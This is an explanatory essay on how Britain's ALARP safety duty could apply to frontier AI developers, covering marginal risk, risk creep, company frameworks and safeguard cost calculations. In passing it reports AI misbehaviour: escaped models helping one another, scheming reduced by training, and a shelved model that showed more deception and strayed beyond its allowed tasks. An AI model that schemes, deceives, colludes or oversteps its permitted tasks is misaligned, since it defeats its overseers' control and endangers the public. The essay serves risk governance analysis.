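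The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, fixing it protects its users, whatever other chatbots do. Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and point out that a second one could double the probability. Ten such models would bring it to about 9.6% if they failed independently. The figure would be lower if they had the same flaws, but could be higher if models that escaped helped one another.

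### Risk creep

Even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly, the total risk could still become very large. Several models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold while their combined effect keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six of these companies, calls this "risk creep". Alaga and Chen warn of the same result if developers move towards post-AI baselines.

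Suppose that, without AI, biological attacks would kill an average of 100 people a year. The figure is invented, and such an average could represent a small chance of an attack that kills many thousands. The table shows what happens as companies release new models under three different rules.

| Models released | Each may add 10% to the current risk | Total may be at most 10% above the risk without AI | ALARP, with a safeguard that removes four-fifths of the added risk |
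|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 102 |
| 5 | 161 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 110 | 122 |
| 20 | 673 | 110 | 149 |

When each company compares its model with the current level of risk, twenty releases that each add 10% multiply the deaths by almost seven without any company breaking the rule. Five companies that each released two models a year would reach twenty releases in two years. A company could also split a large increase between releases. A model that added 21% would fail, but two successive models that each added 10% would pass and have the same effect.

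A fixed baseline prevents this if the limit applies to the total. The first model uses up the whole allowance, and later ones are not allowed to add any risk unless somebody makes an earlier model safer or withdraws it. This seems unfair to latecomers, and somebody has to keep track of the whole industry. If each company only compared its own model with a world without AI, the total could still grow. Twenty models that each independently added ten deaths would bring the average to 300, even though each would pass.

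The Frontier Model Forum also objects to a fixed baseline because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the average from 100 deaths to 115, the total would exceed the limit before anyone released a model. The Forum also thinks companies could not sustain a fixed standard while others ignored it. One approach it describes is for developers to promise safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to do the same. This would keep each company from falling behind its peers, but safeguards could still weaken across the whole industry.

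The ALARP column assumes that developers have a safeguard that removes four-fifths of the risk each model adds, at a cost that is not grossly disproportionate. ALARP requires them to use it, so each release adds 2% instead of 10%. Under the other two rules, a company within its limit could leave the safeguard out. ALARP would also apply to models already in use, so the total could fall as safeguards became cheaper.

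But ALARP alone sets no ceiling. The deaths in that column still rise slowly, and they would rise as fast as in the first column if no reasonable safeguard existed. A ceiling would have to come from a separate limit such as HSE's, which nobody could yet apply to AI models with confidence.

Competitors would also matter under ALARP. In the example, the first model adds ten deaths a year and the safeguard prevents eight of them. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, preventing eight deaths is worth about £18 million a year, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the company might have to spend up to £181 million a year. Now suppose three-quarters of the attackers stopped by the safeguard would switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. The safeguard then prevents only two deaths a year, and the limit falls to about £45 million. The company could refuse a safeguard that cost £100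 million a year but would still have to pay for one that cost £30 million.

A reckless rival could therefore weaken a company's duty, but only to the extent that attackers would switch to the rival's model. If the burden of proof were the same as in British workplace law, the company would have to prove that they would switch.

### The developers' case

If every attacker would switch to another model, the safeguard would save nobody, and the company could do more good by spending the money on something else. A rule that didn't account for switching would make the company pay for safeguards with no benefit.

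Anthropic also makes a broader argument, about pauses in development more than individual safeguards. It says that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe.

Whether a pause does harm depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and its rivals' models together have a 5% chance. If the careful developer pauses, its 1% is removed, so the pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rivals' risk above about 6%. That might happen if the rivals took its customers and grew faster, or if they had been relying on its safety research. Anthropic gives reasons of this kind but doesn't estimate how large the effect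 would be. Any developer could also claim to be the careful one, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors'.

The need to keep up with rivals does not justify leaving out a safeguard that a company could add in a week, because so short a delay would hardly put its lead at risk.

Excusing each company because its own contribution is small is also morally problematic. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers with asbestos mines. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they all helped to cause. An AI company's legal position might be particularly weak if it had recognised a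 danger, introduced a safeguard and then removed it because a competitor had none.

### What the companies changed in 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in 2026, and OpenAI published a second document alongside its existing one. All four now use some form of pre-AI baseline to identify dangers, but they also consider other companies' models.

| Developer | Baseline for identifying dangers | How other companies' models matter |
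|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for known biological and chemical weapons | It may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Anthropic | The best models of 2023, for novel biological and chemical weapons | It may cite them as a reason to go ahead |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI, for misuse | It considers them when deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable |
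| Meta | A world without general-purpose AI | It tests comparable models and publishes the results |

A company could therefore use a different baseline at each stage of the same decision. In the test with novices, the company might classify the new model as dangerous because it adds 13 successes compared with no AI, then accept weaker safeguards because it adds only one compared with a competitor's model.

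Meta moved furthest from comparing itself with competitors. Under its 2025 framework, each of two companies with identical models could have argued that its own was not critical, because a catastrophe could happen without it. Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, a model poses a high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, so both models could qualify. Meta kept the older idea for part of its critical level, which covers models whose release could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and whose risk the company cannot mitigate.

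Google DeepMind reasons in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that releasing a model probably adds little misuse risk if similar public models have few safeguards. It does not list competitors' models among the factors it considers when judging its safeguards against misalignment, where a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. This distinction makes sense because one company's unsafe model does not make another's less likely to escape control. But Google DeepMind may still compare its security against theft with that of similar models for both kinds of risk.

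OpenAI's clause on competitors comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The new framework's rules for accepting and reducing risk do not provide for weaker safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. But OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new one did not withdraw the clause.

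Anthropic made the largest change. In February 2026, it dropped the public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection for future models and let the company lower it if competitors did not match it. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise only if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards.

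In return, Anthropic promised to be more open about its reasoning. It must admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. If it believes that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
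- how the comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This requirement makes risk creep easier to notice, but it does not set a level of risk at which the company would have to stop.

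Anthropic also made some commitments that depend on what competitors do. If it has a clear lead in developing models that can automate AI research, it will delay them until it can make a strong argument that they will not cause a catastrophe. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, again delaying its models if necessary. If even one of these competitors lacks strong safety measures, this second commitment does not apply, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its models to do so.

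Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought the old promise gave the company a reason to deny that a model had become dangerous. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception for lax competitors, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They concluded that being honest about these constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

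They also saw a cost, because a pause by Anthropic would have given governments a clear signal that the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable will probably have less effect if the company releases the model anyway. And since many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, those developers might now weaken their own promises without adopting its new reporting requirements.

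## What an ALARP duty would ask of a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers have no general legal duty to make the risk from their models as low as reasonably practicable. If they had one, a developer that released a model would have to explain what else it could have done to make the model safer, and why it had not. It could not defend the release merely by showing that the model added little to the danger from competitors' models.

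### From a list of hazards to a safety case

A developer about to release a model with expert knowledge of biology would first have to work out what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends that AI developers keep a hazard log, in which safety engineers record each danger and the response to it. The log for this model might include a terrorist asking for help with a weapon, a thief stealing the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions.

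OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The British duty has no such minimum, so the developer would also have to record the risk that the model encourages a suicidal user to harm themselves. The log should also cover the period before release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often use their most advanced models internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

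The developer then adopts good practice. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives examples of safeguards in its chapter on the most capable models, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what people ask and what the model answers, or at first restrict access to people it has vetted.

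Safety engineers first try to design the danger out, then add guards, and rely on instructions last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. By this reasoning, the developer should consider removing papers on pathogens from the training data before it relies on a filter, and should not rely on a rule in its terms of service if it could use a filter. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that the training data is too vast for anyone to find every dangerous text, so the developer will probably need the filter as well.

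Beyond good practice, the developer has to list what more it could do and estimate what each measure would cost.

| Further measure | Danger it would reduce | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Longer testing | Faults that nobody has found yet | Staff time and a later release |
| A better misuse filter | People using the model to cause harm | Computing costs, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Stronger security | Theft of the model | Money, and slower work for the company's own researchers |
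| Release to vetted users first | Misuse, and faults that appear only in real use | Lost sales, and benefits that other users get later |

Longer testing is worthwhile only if the results could change what the developer does. For example, Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of their weld-inspection model's reliability would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 welds with one serious kind of flaw, because it might show that a different inspection method was cheaper. For sound welds, they expect no benefit from further testing, since it is unlikely to change the choice of method.

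Treating a risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a disproportion factor of 10, which means spending up to ten times the value of the safety benefit, the company might have to spend about £51,000. Longer testing makes nobody safer if an AI developer will release its model whatever the tests find, so the developer should decide beforehand which results would stop the release.

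The developer needs a reason for every measure it rejects. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a training method that OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research used to reduce a model's scheming, or covert pursuit of its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer with a fixed limit of 1% could stop there, but one under ALARP would have to find out the cost of getting from 1% to 0.1%.

The developer records its reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the setting it covers, the safety objective, the arguments that the system meets the objective, and the evidence for those arguments. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Di Francesco and colleagues want a safety case for ALARP to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it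 further would be disproportionate. Tests of the finished model can support the first claim, but supporting the second requires the list of measures the developer rejected.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises existing work on AI safety cases for relying too much on tests run shortly before release. Aircraft engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. An AI developer that starts its safety case after training can no longer change the data its model was trained on.

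*Open Problems* questions whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and it may make people feel safer than they are. Even so, the list of rejected measures is useful, because an outsider who cannot judge whether the whole model is safe may be able to judge whether a filter was really too expensive.

Developers that sign the EU code must update their report on a model if its abilities change or a serious incident undermines their case for releasing it. Under ALARP, they would also have to reconsider which safeguards to adopt as safeguards became cheaper.

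### Is a misuse filter worth £20 million?

Suppose the developer is considering a filter that reads every conversation and blocks help with biological weapons. These figures are invented:

- Without the filter, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people.
- The filter would prevent four out of five such attacks.
- The developer will replace the model after two years.
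- The filter costs £10 million a year, of which £8 million is for computing and staff and £2 million is business lost when it blocks harmless questions from biologists.

The filter lowers the yearly probability of an attack from 0.0001 to 0.00002. With 10,000 deaths per attack, that prevents an average of 0.8 deaths a year. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, this is worth about £1.8 million a year, or £3.6 million over two years. The filter costs £20 million, about 5.5 times as much. The developer could therefore refuse it if the disproportion factor were 3, but would have to install it if the factor were 10.

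The result depends heavily on the first figure. The table varies it a thousandfold and leaves everything else the same.

| Yearly chance of an attack without the filter | Benefit over two years | Cost ÷ benefit | Spending limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £36.2 million | 0.55 | £362 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £3.62 million | 5.5 | £36.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | £362,000 | 55 | £3.62 million |
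| 1 in 1,000,000 | £36,200 | 552 | £362,000 |

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the developer has to install the filter even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but if it is 1 in 100,000, the developer can refuse even with a factor of 10. There is no record of such attacks from which to estimate the chance.

The calculation can still settle some cases. In every row with a factor of 10, the developer would have to install an equally good filter if it cost £300,000. If it cost £400 million, the developer could refuse in every row. Between those prices, the answer depends on a probability that experts may dispute.

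HSE's upper limits are no easier to apply. If the annual probability of an attack were 1 in 10,000 and all the victims lived in Britain, the average resident's chance of dying in one each year would be about 1 in 70 million, far below the one in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But HSE's separate limit for large accidents works out at one in a million a year for an event that kills 10,000. The risk from the model is 100 times that limit without the filter and 20 times with it. If the limit applied, the developer could not release the model without much better safeguards.

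A regulator would have to choose its own limit for AI, and the choice would matter. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a safety objective with a limit of 1 in 10 million a year on the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That is a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit for the same number of deaths.

### When nobody knows the probability

One response is to average the estimates, but the disagreement would then be about how to weight them. If an analyst gave the four rows of the table equal weight, the average chance of an attack would be about 1 in 3,600. The filter would then be worth about £10 million, and the developer would have to install it if the factor were 3. But nine-tenths of that average comes from the most pessimistic row. If the analyst gave that row a weight of 1% and the others 33% each, the filter would be worth £1.7 million, and the developer could refuse it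 even if the factor were 10.

A more complicated model would not necessarily help. Di Francesco and colleagues quote an official review of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that mathematical sophistication in banks had provided "false assurance". *Open Problems* considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and safety is critical. It describes an alternative from climate planning, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well across them. The £300,000 filter would easily pass this test. Researchers have hardly tried this method on frontier AI.

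The best reply to the difficulty is that companies mostly meet ALARP by following good practice, without these calculations. A regulator could expect a filter on any model that gives expert help with pathogens, much as HSE expects guards on machines, and ask for calculations only for expensive measures.

When a safeguard's benefit is unknown, a burden of proof like Britain's would count that uncertainty against the developer. Taken to an extreme, this would force developers to adopt every such safeguard. The regulator would have to prevent that by stating which assumptions it accepts.

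### Can a catastrophe justify any cost?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that if risk is probability multiplied by harm, even a negligible chance of human extinction may seem to make a model's risk infinite. The paper suggests ALARP as a solution, because it allows a developer to release a system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

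This works only if the harm has a finite value, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. HSE's value for preventing a death gives a finite figure. With 8 billion people alive, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would prevent eight deaths on average. That is worth £18.1 million, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer might have to spend £181 million. Divided among everyone alive, the £18.1 million is less than a quarter of a penny each, which makes it seem less strange.

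But if the measure lowered the chance by one in a million, the developer might have to spend £181 billion, and nobody can reliably tell these two reductions apart. The calculation also leaves out future generations. If it included everyone who might ever live, even a tiny probability could justify almost any cost.

HSE's framework deals with the two ends of this range without such multiplication. If a developer thought its model had a 1% chance of killing everyone within a year, each person's risk would be a hundred times HSE's upper limit for the public. The developer could not release the model, whatever further safeguards cost. At the other end, British law covers only hazards that are reasonably foreseeable. A regulator could therefore ask for a plausible account of how a disaster would happen before making a developer spend millions to prevent it. The hard cases are in the middle, where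 the route to disaster is plausible and its probability is low but unknown.

### Finding good practice in a young industry

Unlike carmakers, frontier AI developers have few established standards from which to work out their safety requirements, but they can learn from one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 51%.

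That gap suggests that most developers could promise considerably more without inventing new measures. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against other companies' claims that it is impractical. A regulator could reason the same way, but it would first have to check that the measure works, because the scores reflect companies' written frameworks, which some have since revised.

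Developers gain less from copying each other where none of them has a good method. The best commitments combined would score 75% on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. A regulator could therefore demand better governance now, while better risk estimates would depend on more research.

The EU code is another possible source of good practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may indicate what other countries will expect of frontier developers.

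### When the sacrifice is time

In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith counted time as a sacrifice along with money and trouble. For an AI developer, time may be the largest of the three sacrifices, because competitors can release better models while it waits.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

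OpenAI was applying its own threshold. The decision shows that a developer can give up a planned release for safety, but ALARP would also apply to a model that passed the tests. OpenAI would have to ask whether another month of work on GPT-6.2 Astra would reduce the risk enough to justify the wait.

Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a developer £200 million. It would lose £40 million because customers would spend less on its old model, and £160 million because some would leave permanently for a competitor. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to wait if the testing prevented at least £20 million of expected harm. If the harm were an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the testing would meet that threshold by lowering the probability of the attack by about 1 in 1,100.

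If competitors had to wait as well, fewer customers would leave. If no customers left, the cost would fall to £40 million, and a risk reduction of only about 1 in 5,700 would be enough to require the developer to wait. A duty on every developer therefore makes each one's sacrifice smaller, so ALARP can require more of all of them. This is the best reply to the complaint that careful developers lose business to reckless ones.

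A national law could not bind foreign rivals, so the argument remains that America must accept more risk to stay ahead of China. Khlaaf and West (2025) reject this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, saying that putting unreliable AI into weapons and infrastructure would itself weaken American security. That is a good objection to lower standards for military AI, but it does not show that a slower developer would keep its customers.

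In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers all wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A fixed wait is easier to enforce than ALARP, but it lasts just as long whether testers can clear a model in ten days or find a serious fault on day 89. Under ALARP, the length would depend on what more time could achieve. A regulator could use the fixed period as a minimum and require a longer one where there was good reason. Amodei also wants outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Without a power of that kind, a developer could wait out the 90 days and ignore what the testers had found.

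Waiting can also harm people the model would have helped. Suppose the new model would prevent ten deaths a month by spotting illnesses that doctors miss. Four weeks of testing that lowered the chance of the attack by 1 in 1,100 would prevent about nine deaths on average, so the delay would do about as much harm as good. HSE might not let the developer count the patients harmed by the delay, because it counts added risks only as far as the dutyholder controls them.

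The developer can often avoid this choice by releasing the model in stages. It could give hospitals access immediately and make the general public wait. Filters can be selective too. The EU code encourages developers to find methods that reduce biological risks without taking useful abilities away from medical researchers.

### Who would check the developer's reasons?

ALARP relies on someone who can judge whether a reason for refusing a safeguard is good. Many developers have made no provision for this internally. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

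Regulators may not have enough experts either. When the EU code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Future of Life Institute publishes their statement with the text of the code. Buhl and colleagues had already warned that developers and regulators would need more capacity to review safety cases before relying on them.

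Outside auditors could do some of the work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups had asked the Senate to make independent audits compulsory, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. There is a precedent in banking. Under British rules, banks are expected to keep a list of all their models and have an independent team challenge them, according to Di Francesco and colleagues.

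Putting the burden of proof on the developer would also help an understaffed regulator. The developer would have to supply and defend figures for what a filter costs, so the regulator would not have to work them out. The regulator could start with obvious omissions, such as a safeguard that three competitors already use.

Auditors can check a developer's reasoning, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. Khlaaf and West argue that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave that decision to public institutions. British ALARP partly does this. HSE publishes the upper limits on risk and the value of preventing a death, while the company makes the first judgement about each safeguard and has to defend that judgement.

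### Which existing duties resemble ALARP?

| Law or proposal | What it asks of developers | Resemblance to ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Keep risk within limits they set in advance | Partial |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Slight |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Depends on the test for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Admit government evaluators and accept liability for some harms | Depends on what the regulator requires |
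| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Undergo evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Slight |
| British workplace safety law | Take every reasonably practicable precaution, mainly as employers | It is the ALARP duty |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers that use the code to comply must add a safety margin to their risk limits, in case tests miss a model's abilities or people get around its safeguards. They may not release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable.

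The code comes closest to ALARP where it says that developers will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". But its main test is whether the risk is acceptable, and a developer that passes does not have to show that further safeguards would cost too much. OpenAI's framework likewise allows the company to release a model if the remaining risk is acceptable.

The code also exempts a developer from protecting its model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. ALARP would probably not require that protection either, because a thief would gain little.

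California's law requires developers to keep their own promises, so a developer that promises little has little to do to comply. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that had promised the £20 million filter might find it cheaper to break the promise if it considered only the fine.

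The three bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act the strongest so far. Three members of the House had announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

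A power to block models could support either standard. If the regulator approved every model below a set level of risk, developers would have no reason to reduce risk further. If it also asked developers which safety measures they had left out and why, the system would work much like ALARP. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, like product liability, would give developers a weaker incentive than ALARP would.

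British law already applies the full test to employers who use AI at work. A warehouse company that uses a model to direct its forklift trucks has to assess the risk of collisions and take reasonable precautions, such as putting a barrier between the trucks and the staff.

The same law also protects people outside the business, so a prosecutor might try to use it against an AI developer based in Britain. The prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a law about the conduct of a business covers what a stranger does with the developer's chatbot.
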